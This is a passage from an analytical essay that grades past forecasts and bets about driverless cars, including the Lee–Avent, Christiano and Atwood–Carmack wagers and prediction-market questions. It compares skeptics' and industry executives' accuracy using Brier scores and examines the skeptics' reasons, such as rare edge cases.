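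How accurate Shladover looks depends on which of his three forecasts is quoted. He looks well informed if it is the forecast that Level 4 would arrive within a decade, and badly mistaken if it is the one about freeways. It is too early to judge the third, the 2075 date that Dodwell repeated.

Dates also change when people repeat them, as Shladover found with 2040. The headlines about Wentz and Litman made both men sound decades more pessimistic about the technology than they were, so they would be easy to mock once the first driverless taxis appeared.

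Almost none of these remarks came with a probability. Shladover wrote that freeway systems would "probably" be the most widespread kind of Level 4. If "probably" meant 60 percent, his Brier score for that forecast is 0.36. If it meant 90 percent, the score is 0.81, more than twice as bad. His article doesn't indicate which he meant. Marcus did sort his predictions for 2025 by high, medium and low confidence, but he put no numbers on them. Calibration can't be measured from a single forecast, so Dodwell's column doesn't show whether he is a good judge of technology.

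## Bets on driverless cars

A bet supplies most of what the essays and interviews lacked. Each side has a reason to insist on clear terms, the two agree on a date, and the odds give some indication of how sure each of them was. Wired's *Wanna Bet?*, a 2002 article about a new foundation for long-term wagers, called most pronouncements about the future "just cheap talk, rarely revisited," but bettors have to revisit their predictions to settle who owes money.

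At even odds, both sides stake the same amount, so the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the event is more than 50 percent likely and worth opposing for anyone who thinks it is less likely. The British bookmaker Ladbrokes once offered odds of 1/2 that Google's driverless car would be in legal use in Europe and the United States before 2025. At those odds, a bettor stakes two pounds to win one and breaks even if the event happens two times in three. The odds therefore implied a probability of at most 67 percent, and less after subtracting the bookmaker's built-in profit, although Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the oddsmakers as "near certain."

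### A nap on the way to Philadelphia

In November 2010 the writer Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed and bet him $500. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) records the terms. Avent wins if, on his daughter's 16th birthday in 2026, a person without a license can legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrives. The car can be a taxi, but it must be generally available, and nobody may help guide it "either in the car or over the air."

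On these terms Lee has won, because no company sold such a trip by the girl's birthday. She was already born when the two men bet, so that birthday fell no later than early November 2026. Washington did not have a local service either. In 2026 a council member introduced a bill that could have allowed driverless taxis there by the end of the year, according to a reader's comment on the journalist Marc Gunther's newsletter. In the argument that National Review quoted, Lee had predicted that "the timidity of government regulators" would delay approval beyond 2026.

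Lee also wrote that he doubted self-driving cars would be "available to consumers before the 2030s." On that sentence alone, he could be judged wrong by ten years, since Waymo opened its taxis to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but his bet was about a much harder trip. The bet also had a clause about remote help. Brooks left remote help out of his 2018 forecasts and later refused to count cars that relied on it, although he could have put it in his terms, as Lee had done eight years before those forecasts.

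### Christiano's dozen bets

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made similar bets about a dozen times, and he lost them all.

Christiano lost the bet by a wide margin. By his account, the first service that might have met the terms was in Phoenix in 2022. When he conceded, a reader pointed out that Cruise was taking riders in several cities and planned to expand to more, but even with the planned cities, the reader's list came to eight. Another reader argued that San Francisco shouldn't count, because Waymo had an exclusive waiting list there and Cruise served many of its users only at night and in half the city.

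Christiano recorded his probabilities as well as his bets. In April 2016 he gave ten cities a 60 percent chance. By mid-2017 he was at 50 to 60 percent, and by 2018 he was under 50. He made the bets mainly to test a general idea, that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do. He wasn't trying to make money. At 60 percent, he could expect to gain 20 cents for each dollar he staked:

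0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20.

At even odds, an opponent who thought the chance was 10 percent could expect to gain 80 cents per dollar bet, and should have been willing to risk up to nine dollars to win one. The even odds therefore don't show how confident the skeptics were. They were also a good deal for those skeptics, as Christiano later recognized when he wrote that a lower estimate would have led him to make fewer bets at better odds.

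His dozen lost bets all concerned nearly the same event, which he thought 60 percent likely, so by his own estimate he had a 40 percent chance of losing them all. If they had concerned twelve unrelated events, each 60 percent likely, that chance would have been about one in 60,000. A skeptic who thought the event 10 percent likely would have put the chance of his losing every bet at 90 percent. The result therefore favors the skeptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, which is only modest evidence that the skeptic understood the subject better.

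Looking back in 2023, Christiano thought the evidence available in 2016 justified an estimate of 30 to 40 percent. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough," and had given too little weight to experts who sensed obstacles they could not easily put into words. However, he thought 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60, because the timing depended on so many chance events, including a pandemic that set back the ride-hailing business.

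The later history is consistent with his revised estimate but doesn't confirm it. Waymo reached ten cities about three years after his deadline, so 2023 was not an absurd date. But a skeptic could without contradiction have given ten cities a 10 percent chance by 2023 and a 50 percent chance by 2026. We can't tell from the bets whether any of his opponents thought that, because they would have won whether they expected ten cities in 2026 or in 2060.

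Christiano's account of his opponents' views is probably more informative than the bets. Almost everyone he talked to in technology companies and universities thought 50 percent was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said that figure seemed crazy. He concluded that the industry's reputation for overoptimism rested mostly on vague headlines, high company valuations and Elon Musk, and that investors could sensibly have paid those valuations for a modest chance of success. His acquaintances were not a random sample, but if they were at all typical, engineers were much more skeptical in private than their employers' announcements suggested.

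### Ten cities, counted four ways

After Christiano conceded, a reader asked whether he would take the same bet at even odds for July 2028. He said yes. The bet was now that "a member of the public can hail a self-driving car" in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Christiano gave a median of 2.5 years, meaning he thought this was as likely as not to happen by January 2026. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute, and he told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable the number was.

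Waymo reached its tenth such city between February and October 2026, depending on whether service only for invited riders counts and whether San Jose is separate from San Francisco. October best fits the phrase "a member of the public". Measured against that date, Christiano was nine months too optimistic, which is a good result for a forecast 30 months ahead, especially since Cruise took its cars off the road three months after he wrote.

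Some of his original bets set a higher threshold, requiring a service that people could use for more than half of a city's commutes. He estimated this share by multiplying the share of days with suitable weather by the share of homes and workplaces inside the service area. His median forecast was that ten cities would meet this standard in 3.5 years, or by January 2027. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because in September 2026 Waymo still covered only a small part of Dallas and of Houston.

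Shortly before the three-year mark, Christiano wrote that driverless taxis had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016. He had lost bets to skeptics, but he thought they had been too pessimistic. His losses are consistent with that view, since the bets covered only the period up to July 2023.

Traders on Manifold disagreed much more about what counted. *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* set a deadline of January 1, 2025, and excluded any service with a "remote human driver." In late 2024 traders put the chance at 73 percent. One listed ten cities as already qualifying, six of them in China. Another replied that none of the Chinese services could count, because people helped the cars remotely. Others asked about waiting lists and about Wuhan, where one traveler said that whether a car had a driver depended on the route.

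Two traders, one on each side, sold their positions because they could no longer tell what they were betting on. The question's creator, who would decide the result, explained that the specific rules existed only to make "widely deployed" measurable, and asked for advice on interpreting them. One trader advised the creator to sell too, to judge without bias. A price of 73 percent in such a market depends on both how likely the taxis are to arrive and how likely the creator is to rule that they have.

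How a bet defines "city" can change its result, even when the definition is clear. Manifold's *How many top-50 US metros will Waymo serve* resolves on the number of metropolitan areas served at the end of 2026, including those with a waiting list, so Orlando and San Jose both count. Under this rule, Waymo's 14 cities in September 2026 amount to 15 metropolitan areas, and Las Vegas, where it also launched in 2026, would make 16. In September 2024, the few people trading on the question gave a 42 percent chance to a total between 9 and 16 and a 33 percent chance to eight or fewer. One more launch in December could push the total above the range they thought most likely.

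### Level 5 by 2030

The best-known personal bet on driverless cars dates from March 2022, when Jeff Atwood, a skeptic who co-founded the programmers' site Stack Overflow, bet against John Carmack, an optimist and programmer famous for the video game Doom. The loser will give $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice.

In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood writes that Carmack wins if "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. SAE J3016 is the standard for levels of automation. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States. The car must handle all driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, with no human attention during the journey. Atwood thinks everyone is underestimating how hard this is.

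With three years left, Atwood is ahead only because the bet requires Level 5 cars, and none exist. Carmack would already have won if the bet had required Level 4, since Waymo carries passengers in at least six of the ten largest cities, including Los Angeles, Phoenix and Houston.

The terms also mention only major cities but require Level 5, and a car that can drive itself only in major cities is not Level 5. To win, Carmack needs a car that can also manage a mountain road in the snow. The requirement of no human attention could cause another dispute. Remote assistance is acceptable if the requirement applies only to the passenger, but if it applies to everyone, a car that sometimes needs an operations center's help with a blocked lane would fail.

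Traders seem to have been confused by the same combination. In June 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* put the chance for 2029 at 48 percent. To count, a car must be available to ordinary consumers in the United States and Europe for not much more than the price of an expensive car. In December 2025, traders on another Manifold question gave an 89 percent chance that "fully autonomous (level 5)" cars would be available in a major US city before 2030. Six months of progress might explain some of the gap, but it is more likely that many traders on the second question read "in a major US city" and thought of Waymo's cars.

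### Betting on Tesla

In June 2025, users of Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on predictions, could bet on whether Tesla would launch its robotaxi service that month. Tesla did begin charging for rides in Austin, but the bet's terms required a service open to any resident, and Tesla accepted only invited riders, many of them fans with large online followings. Fortune (2025) reported that one account had bought 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each, or roughly $50,000 in total. Selling on the last day would have lost 86 percent of that, which means the price had fallen below 2 cents a share, implying less than a 2 percent chance of winning.

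Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) had a looser rule on public access. It required only that ten riders whom Tesla had not handpicked take a ride by the end of August, and according to the market's rules, Tesla met this condition. The launch also had to be Level 4, and the rules excluded a backup driver in the driver's seat. Nobody had anticipated that Tesla would put its safety monitor in the passenger seat. The creator had to add a rule after the fact, while Tesla's admirers and critics each thought the answer was obvious. The market's probability fell to 10 percent.

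In April 2025 the AGI Friday newsletter post *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, which accompanied the market, predicted that Tesla would not launch a Level 4 service in Austin in June, July or August. Its writer had been optimistic in 2011, predicting that cars would drive themselves on freeways by 2021 with a person ready to take over. The 2025 forecast contradicted Musk's promise of unsupervised cars in Austin in June, and it was right, because an employee supervised every ride that summer.

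Gary Marcus has a bet with the forecaster Nathan Young on the progress of Waymo's robotaxis compared with Tesla's. The bet ends this month. Soon after it became public, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) gave Marcus a 66 percent chance of winning, Young 27 percent and some other outcome 8 percent, based on only eight forecasters. By November 2025, 58 forecasters gave Marcus a 90 percent chance. Metaculus expects to settle the question by March 2027.

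Marcus has presumably taken Waymo's side of the bet, since his odds improved as Tesla's expansion stalled. He should win easily if the bet is decided by the number of driverless cars or rides. Sherwood News reported around May 2026 that people had spotted 12 of Tesla's 40 taxis in Austin driving unsupervised in the previous week, plus two each in Dallas and Houston. Tesla's 500 or more taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area all had someone behind the wheel, while Waymo had more than 3,000 driverless cars.

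Despite those numbers, Manifold traders gave Tesla a 13 percent chance that month on the question *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* The question counts any ride in any Tesla with nobody monitoring the road, including rides in private cars. If Tesla had switched on unsupervised driving for its customers, its total could have overtaken Waymo's within weeks.

A win for Marcus would be little evidence that he was right to doubt driverless cars. If he has backed Waymo, his bet depends on the success of taxis that he did not consider truly self-driving in August 2023.

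### Las Vegas, twice

The foundation that Wired described in 2002 became Long Bets, a public register of wagers whose winnings go to charity. In 2016, two of its users bet on driverless cars in Las Vegas. According to Gwern's listing of the terms, the optimist predicted that the cars would be "commercially available" in the city by May 27, 2024, and could make point-to-point trips outside the city center without needing a passenger ready to take manual control.

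Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, put the same claim to forecasters on Metaculus. The question resolved as No, and the final forecast from 126 people gave it a 1 percent chance. That forecast was accurate but unimpressive, since by the last day it was clear that Las Vegas had no such service.

Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas about 15 months after the deadline. The service might not have won the bet even if it had opened in time, because the bet seems to have required trips beyond the city center to wherever the passenger wanted, rather than between fixed stops.

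After the original deadline passed, forecasters set a new one five years later. Metaculus' *Long bet rerun* (2024) asks whether driverless cars will be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 28, 2029. Around the end of 2024, 26 forecasters put the chance at 80 percent. The estimate rose to 85 percent by mid-2025 and was unchanged that November, although Zoox had opened in between. Either the forecasters thought Zoox's fixed stops did not satisfy the terms, or few of them had updated their forecasts.

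The case for Yes has since become stronger, so a skeptic who won in 2024 would be unwise to repeat the bet on the same terms. Motional, another driverless-car company, planned to begin driverless commercial service in Las Vegas in 2026, according to *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026). Waymo launched there that year.

### Why even odds on Long Bets are not quite even

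Long Bets allows only even odds, but its bettors should have been surer than 50 percent. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, pointed out that the stakes sit in a cautious fund for years. He guessed that the fund earned 3 percent a year, against 7 percent in the stock market. A donor who cares only about how much the charity receives should then bet for t years only if the chance of winning is more than

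½ × (1.07 / 1.03)^t.

For an eight-year bet like the one on Las Vegas, a careful optimist would have needed to think the event at least 68 percent likely, and a careful skeptic at most 32 percent. A bet longer than about 18 years would not be worth making even for someone certain to win.

Few people seem to bet so carefully. Gwern reviewed the site's expired predictions on all subjects and found more than three times as many false as true. Most of those predictions had never attracted an opponent. In February 2017, the site had about 207 open predictions and only 29 bets.

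In one of those unmatched predictions, a skeptic said that no fully autonomous car "will be marketed to the general public by 2025." Gwern gave the prediction a 20 percent chance in 2017. The skeptic was right if "marketed" means sold, but not if it includes selling rides, which Waymo was already doing by then. An opponent with money at stake would probably have asked the skeptic to define the word.

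People also bet for reasons other than profit. Christiano wanted to stake out a position, and Carmack suggested his bet as a way to publicize science and engineering. Lee hoped to lose, and Atwood promised to open champagne if he lost his bet. For people who want driverless cars, betting against them is a little like insurance, since they get either the cars or the money. Lee's $500 over nearly 16 years was about $31 a year, too little to get people to study the subject if they didn't already want to.

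The people who bet also don't represent everyone who had an opinion. At even odds, only people who gave Christiano's prediction less than a 50 percent chance would bet against him, so his opponents were all skeptics. Executives who announced dates for their companies seldom bet on either side, and they can ignore a challenge with little consequence. Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet for Musk, about AI in general rather than cars, and got no answer. Musk may have doubted his own forecast, or he may not have cared about a sum that was trivial for him.

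### Quiggin's mistake

The Australian economist John Quiggin admitted that he had been wrong about self-driving cars, though he had no bet to settle. Writing as John Q (2021), in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, he called his earlier enthusiasm "massively premature" and tried to explain his mistake. He had long argued that computing was advancing quickly while transport stood still. When self-driving cars succeeded in desert trials, he concluded that advances in computing had finally reached transport, but success there solved only the easiest part of the problem.

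He also admitted to wishful thinking. He had never liked driving, he was approaching the age at which a self-driving car would be most useful, and he liked the idea of getting bad drivers away from the wheel. He also tended to defend his public positions stubbornly.

Quiggin's readers suggested why he had been too optimistic. One thought he had seen machine learning succeed at speech and images without noticing how much that success depended on choosing suitable problems. Another thought he should have listened to the engineers at established carmakers, who were moving slowly, perhaps for good reason. A few readers were deeply pessimistic. David Littleboy wrote that driverless cars would continue not to happen because the current approach to AI was "a crock." Another commenter compared artificial networks with the brain and concluded that simulating human intelligence would probably remain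 out of reach for as long as civilization lasted, though driving may not require anything like that.

When Quiggin wrote this in December 2021, Waymo's service near Phoenix had been open to the public for 14 months, and San Francisco would get paid driverless rides at all hours 20 months later. CasparC, the reader who now looks most perceptive, thought new technologies first show promise and then disappoint, before people realize they have arrived in an unexpected form. Quiggin's account gives no date or probability for his original expectation, so it is impossible to tell how many years off he was.

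## Skeptics and industry compared

The skeptics were much better calibrated than the industry on forecasts that came due by the end of 2023. Their lead shrinks on later forecasts, and it may disappear if a ride in another company's driverless taxi counts as fulfilling an executive's prediction of a driverless car.

### Brooks's list

The usual evidence against the industry is a list of forecasts that Brooks copied from a website in 2017 and has reprinted in many of his scorecards. In January 2026 Brooks counted 20 forecasts on the list and said the deadlines for 18 had passed. He wrote that none of those 18 had come true, either on time or since.

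If "will happen by year X" means a probability of 90 percent, each of the 18 misses has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who gave each announcement a 50 percent chance of coming true would have had a far smaller error of 0.25.

Brooks counted 21 forecasts in January 2021 and 23 a year later, with 17 of the 23 due by the end of 2021. His source, Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, has 26 entries. The entries match his count of 23 if Intel's forecast for 2022, one of Musk's for 2023 and an engineering association's for 2040 are left out. By January 2026, 21 of those 23 had come due, not 18. The difference affects the score only if some of the forecasts came true.

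*Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) describes the forecasters as industry executives. Most were, but the 23 entries include a US Secretary of Transportation and Robert Hartwig, who headed an insurance industry institute. In 2013 Hartwig expected truly autonomous vehicles to take 15 to 20 years to populate American roads. He belongs with the skeptics because the carmakers were predicting earlier dates.

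### What the executives had predicted

Some executives promised products from their own companies. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive said the company would supply taxi fleets with cars that had no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. In 2019 his successor, Jim Hackett, kept the date but admitted that the industry had underestimated the problem, and The National's *Driverless cars* reported that the 2021 car would be much less capable than people had imagined. Ford never launched it. NuTonomy, a startup testing taxis in Singapore, planned a commercial service there by 2018 and fleets in ten cities worldwide by 2020. Neither company's forecast came true, even on a generous reading.

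Other forecasts required only that some company have driverless cars. The entry for General Motors comes from its head of foresight and trends, who said in 2016 that most people in the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner. GM itself had promised nothing. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix in October 2020, so the forecast was right if one service is enough. Ford's head of product development expected Level 4 cars to reach the market by 2020, which was also right if selling rides counts as reaching the market. Volkswagen's head of digital strategy expected the first self-driving cars on the market by 2019, without claiming that they would be Volkswagens, and was wrong by about ten months.

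Toyota's forecast for 2020 should not be on the list. Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017) explains that Toyota meant cars that could enter and leave a highway and change lanes without the driver's input, which a Level 2 car can do.

Two of the older forecasts look better than Brooks's verdict suggests. In January 2014 Daimler's chairman said that cars needing no human intervention, perhaps without even a steering wheel, could be available by 2025. Zoox opened its taxis, which have no steering wheel, to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Brooks describes them in the same post where he writes that no forecast has come true. Later in 2014, Jaguar Land Rover's research director said that fully autonomous driving would happen "for Jaguar and Land Rover" within ten years. By 2024 Waymo was running driverless Jaguars in San Francisco. The director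 presumably meant cars that Jaguar would sell, but he didn't specify that.

Brooks would reject these successes because people help the cars remotely. He applies the same rule when he grades his own forecast for 2032. A fair comparison must apply one rule to both skeptics and industry. On a strict reading, a taxi that gets remote help doesn't count, and "on the market" means on sale. On a loose reading, any driverless taxi service open to the public counts, whoever runs it.

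With every doubtful case decided in the industry's favor, seven of the 21 forecasts pass the loose reading. They are the ones from GM, Daimler, Jaguar Land Rover, the Secretary of Transportation and Nvidia, and two of Ford's three. The score is then

(14 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 21 = 0.54,

which is still more than twice as bad as saying 50 percent every time. The industry would have needed 15 successes to do as well as that. If "will" meant only 60 percent, the strict score is 0.36 and the loose one 0.29. As long as fewer than half the forecasts come true, any probability above 50 percent does worse than 0.25.

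### Sixteen skeptical claims

Ten "no earlier than" claims, one of which failed, have an average Brier score of 0.0925 if each claim meant a 5 percent chance of an earlier arrival, and 0.10 if each meant a 20 percent chance.

The next table replaces this imaginary record with real claims whose dates have passed, plus two that may already have failed. It includes bets, because a bet that something won't happen by a certain date is also a dated prediction. It leaves out Brooks's forecasts about fifty cities and a district closed to human drivers, which will probably prove correct but whose dates have not yet passed.

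| What would not happen | Skeptic | Before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars at retail | Cringely | end of 2019 | Held |
| Any Tesla robotaxi | Brooks | end of 2020 | Held |
| Freeway lane for driverless cars | Brooks | 2021 | Held |
| Restricted taxi service in a major US city | Brooks | 2022 | Held |
| Package delivery business | Brooks | 2023 | Held |
| Profitable self-parking garage | Brooks | 2023 | Held |
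| Ride services in ten US cities | Christiano's opponents | July 2023 | Held |
| Freeway lane for faster, communicating cars | Brooks | 2024 | Held |
| Driverless cars throughout Las Vegas | Long Bets user | May 2024 | Held |
| Taxi services in ten major US cities | Brooks | 2025 | Held |
| Level 4 Tesla service in Austin | AGI Friday | end of August 2025 | Held |
| Spread beyond "a modest number of cities" | Marcus | end of 2025 | Held |
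| Sleeping from Washington to Philadelphia | Lee | late 2026 | Held |
| Autonomous car "marketed to the general public" | Long Bets user | 2025 | Failed if rides count |
| Cars "available to consumers" | Lee | 2030s | Failed if rides count |
| Taxi with arbitrary stops | Brooks | 2032 | Disputed |

If Brooks's disputed forecast counts as a success and "marketed" and "available" mean on sale, no forecast has failed, and the average score is 0.0025 at 5 percent and 0.04 at 20 percent. If only the disputed forecast failed, the averages are 0.06 and 0.08. On the loose reading, the forecasts in the last three rows all failed, and the averages are 0.17 and 0.15. In all three cases, the skeptics beat both the executives and a forecaster who always says 50 percent.

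Some of these claims were too easy, though. Nobody was building the freeway lanes or the garage, Cringely's forecast covered only nine months, and Marcus was predicting one more year of gradual growth. Without those five claims, 11 remain. If three of them failed, a skeptic who meant a 5 percent chance of being wrong scores 0.25, no better than someone who answered 50 percent every time, while one who meant 20 percent scores 0.20.

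Whether the skeptics were well calibrated in absolute terms depends on how much confidence they meant to express. One failure in 16 claims is about 6 percent, close to what we would expect if each claim had a 5 percent risk of failing. Three failures are 19 percent, close to what we would expect from a 20 percent risk. Brooks said he was 100 percent sure of his dates, so on the loose reading he was overconfident. Executives who meant that they were 90 percent sure were overconfident on any reading, because at best a third of their forecasts came true.

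Paul Christiano (2023) stated his probabilities, so they can be scored without guesswork. His 60 percent for driverless cars in ten cities by July 2023 scores 0.36, and 35 percent, the middle of the range he later preferred, would have scored 0.12. If ten cities had arrived in time, the original estimate would have scored better, at 0.16 against 0.42. One result can't show which estimate was better when he made the forecast. He also wrote that his later predictions about AI had missed about equally often in both directions, so he did not conclude that he was generally too optimistic.

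### Is the comparison fair?

Brooks took the executives' forecasts from a website he chose, rather than picking them one by one, and the website's selection is uneven. Ford appears three times among the 21 forecasts due, and Nissan and Audi twice each. Misses by the same company are not independent, so these forecasts are weaker evidence about the industry than 21 independent ones would be. Brooks also wrote that he couldn't fit a couple of entries onto his slide. One was evidently the October 2012 prediction by Intel's technology chief that driverless cars would be available within ten years, because Brooks said in January 2021 that nothing on his list would come due between 2021 and 2024. On the loose reading, Intel's prediction was right.

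Google's entry on the list is Sergey Brin's 2012 promise to have cars on the market by 2018, which was about two years too early. Google might have fared better with a later prediction. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* mentions a 2015 claim that Google would have a final product in five years, and Waymo opened to the public in the fifth year. It was only a taxi service in a few Phoenix suburbs, so "final product" is generous, but the date was accurate. Google was also predicting its own work.

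An independent compilation suggests that the dates Brooks collected were typical. In 2018 the consultancy BDO averaged a range of industry forecasts and arrived at early 2021, according to Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018). The average was June 11, 2021 for carmakers and March 14, 2020 for ride-hailing companies and technology suppliers. Waymo's Phoenix launch fell between those two dates. The industry's average was almost exactly right as a forecast of the first public service anywhere, but most of the individual companies were badly wrong about their own cars.

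A more serious objection is that many of the dates weren't sincere forecasts. An executive may name a year to set a target for engineers or to impress investors. Brooks remarked that Musk's promise of a million robotaxis had certainly helped Tesla's share price. According to Brooks, Musk then predicted in July 2020 that Level 5 would arrive that year, and in December that full autonomy would arrive in 2021. If such dates are advertising, 90 percent is the wrong probability to assign them, and the score doesn't measure what anyone believed. The engineers Christiano spoke to in private were far more doubtful. But cities, investors and car buyers heard the public announcements, and the score does measure how far those would have misled them.

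The pandemic might also excuse some of the misses, since ten of the 21 dates fell in 2020 or 2021. Brooks makes no allowance for it, because he thinks optimists go wrong precisely by leaving out the unexpected. Christiano is more forgiving. Their disagreement doesn't make much difference here, because a pandemic could explain a delay of a year or two, but the cars that Ford, BMW and Nissan had promised for 2020 and 2021 still didn't exist at the end of 2025.

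The form of the claims also favored the skeptics, since a NET claim isn't wrong if the event comes late or never. They did much worse when they predicted that something would happen. Shladover was right that Level 4 cars would probably arrive within a decade, but wrong that private cars on freeways would probably be the most common kind. If "probably" meant 70 percent, the two predictions have an average Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 he would have gotten by saying 50 percent for both. Litman's assumption that sales would start around 2020 was also wrong, and Brooks's forecast that a city would close a district to human drivers by 2031 is on track to be wrong too.

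People also remember skeptics who turned out to be right. Half of the 16 claims are Brooks's, and newspapers had more reason to write about him after Cruise collapsed than if robotaxis had filled the streets in 2020. Some forgotten critic may well have wrongly predicted in 2015 that no car would carry the public without a driver before 2030.

As a rough calculation, suppose the skeptics' record has one failure in 16 predictions, scored at 5 percent. Adding five forgotten failures would push the average score above 0.25. It would take about 130 to make it as bad as the executives' 0.81. Forgotten failures could therefore easily undermine the case that skeptics were good forecasters, but they probably couldn't make skeptics look worse than the companies' announcements taken at face value.

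Not all robotics experts disagreed with the carmakers. In December 2016 Henrik Christensen, who directed a robotics institute at the University of California, San Diego, predicted that children born then would never get to drive a car, a bolder claim about the consequences of driverless cars than almost anyone else made. According to the World Economic Forum's *The car industry is heading towards a driverless future*, he expected driverless cars in 10 to 15 years, while carmakers were saying five. His estimate was too cautious if driverless taxis count.

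The same article quotes a cautious forecast from inside the industry. Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5. Toyota was on Brooks's list at the time.

### Before and after 2023

The next table separates predictions due by the end of 2023 from those due later. Seventeen of the industry's 21 forecasts and eight of the skeptics' 16 claims are in the earlier group. The skeptics' three disputed claims are all in the later group.

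| | Due by 2023 | Due later |
|---|---|---|
| Industry at 90 percent, strict reading | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Industry at 90 percent, loose reading | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Skeptics at 5 percent, strict reading | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Skeptics at 5 percent, only Brooks's disputed claim fails | under 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Skeptics at 5 percent, loose reading | under 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Skeptics at 20 percent, loose reading | 0.04 | 0.27 |

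Every skeptical claim from the earlier period held, and the industry's claims did badly even when every doubtful case was counted in their favor. That result is as clear as this kind of evidence allows.

The result for the later period depends on whether the reading is strict or loose. The skeptics keep their whole lead under the strict reading, but the industry does better under the loose one, scoring 0.21 against the skeptics' 0.27 or 0.34 (lower is better).

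That reversal is partly an artifact. Two of the skeptics' three failures are claims dated to the 2030s, and a claim dated that late can enter the table now only if it has already failed. Without those two, the skeptics score 0.15 at 5 percent and 0.14 at 20 percent, slightly better than the industry. The industry's later group also has only four forecasts, so changing the verdict on one moves its average by 0.20. Counting the Jaguar forecast as a failure because Waymo supplied the software would raise the industry's score to 0.41.

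Those four forecasts were made between 2012 and 2015 and covered periods of at least ten years. The industry did much worse with forecasts of three to five years. A commenter on Christiano's review cited Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. The four forecasts fit this law but are too few to confirm it.

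The skeptics' later forecasts are becoming harder to grade. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's warning from January 2025 that if Waymo could not succeed within two years, large-scale use of remotely assisted cars would be dead for at least a decade or two. That period ends next month. Waymo has expanded from three cities to more than a dozen, but Brooks's test also required it to be near profitability, and the company's public figures don't show whether it is.

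The industry looks a little better when errors are measured in years than when predictions are counted as hits and misses. NuTonomy promised a commercial city taxi service by 2018, and Brooks said that one with arbitrary stops would not come before 2032. Waymo's San Francisco service opened to everyone in June 2024, about five and a half years after the end of 2018 and seven and a half years before 2032. Brooks was much closer on when service would reach ten cities. NuTonomy said 2020, Brooks said not before 2025, and Waymo reached ten in 2026.

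## The skeptics' reasons, checked against events

The skeptics' reasons matter as much as their dates, because a forecaster who was right for a bad reason is unreliable on the next question. Skeptics repeatedly gave four reasons: software would fail in situations it had never seen, everyday driving was harder than it looked, roads would have to change first, and new technology spreads slowly.

### Situations the software has never seen

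Driverless cars learn much of what they do from examples. In a 2016 interview that he reprinted in August 2023, Marcus argued that such a system is reliable only where the road resembles its training data. It might drive very well in clear weather in Palo Alto but badly in New York, where people drive differently. If a parade fills the street, even a person who knows little about parades can see that they should stop and wait. Marcus thought the cars were memorizing instead of reasoning, and he added in 2023 that no amount of data would cover everything.

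Good average performance does little to answer this argument. In Scientific American, Shladover estimated from 2011 figures that American drivers had an injury crash about once in every 64,000 hours of driving. A car that drove perfectly except for one second in every 1,000 hours would be right 99.99997 percent of the time. If it crashed and injured someone in that second, it would still have injury crashes about 64 times as often as human drivers.

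More data helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles on average. It then meets some odd situation every 1,000 miles. After ten million miles of data collection, the chance that a given kind has never come up is

e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37,

so about 3,700 kinds are still new, and the car meets one of them every 2,700 miles. This assumes that the software learns each situation perfectly from a single example.

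A hundred million miles of driving would cover nearly all of that list, but the real list may have no end. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes a "heavy tail" of events that are individually unlikely but so numerous that their combined risk is large. Many of his examples are new combinations of ordinary things. A car at a stop sign should stop and then go when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the sign's pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around.

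A large fleet also encounters rare situations often. A typical motorist would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century. Waymo's fleet was driving four million miles a week in February 2026, so it would have encountered one about four times a week.

Marcus was right that strange failures would continue. A driverless car got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco in August 2023, and three years later Waymo's cars were still entering construction zones. His concern about new places has held up less well. Waymo added nine areas in 2026 and carried its first public riders in Denver about a year after it began testing there. Software that had only memorized Phoenix could not have done that, although Waymo still collects data in each new city before opening there.

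### How the companies responded

The companies never found a way to train their cars for everything. They kept the cars away from many strange situations and tried to make the rest less dangerous.

The simplest method is to restrict the service area. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reported that Waymo had set its own boundaries there, which took in most but not all of the city. The company had also spent months collecting three-dimensional data on the streets. A detailed map gives the expected positions of lanes and signs, so the car can use its sensors mainly to detect what has changed. In Marcus's terms, Waymo made the real world look more like the training data.

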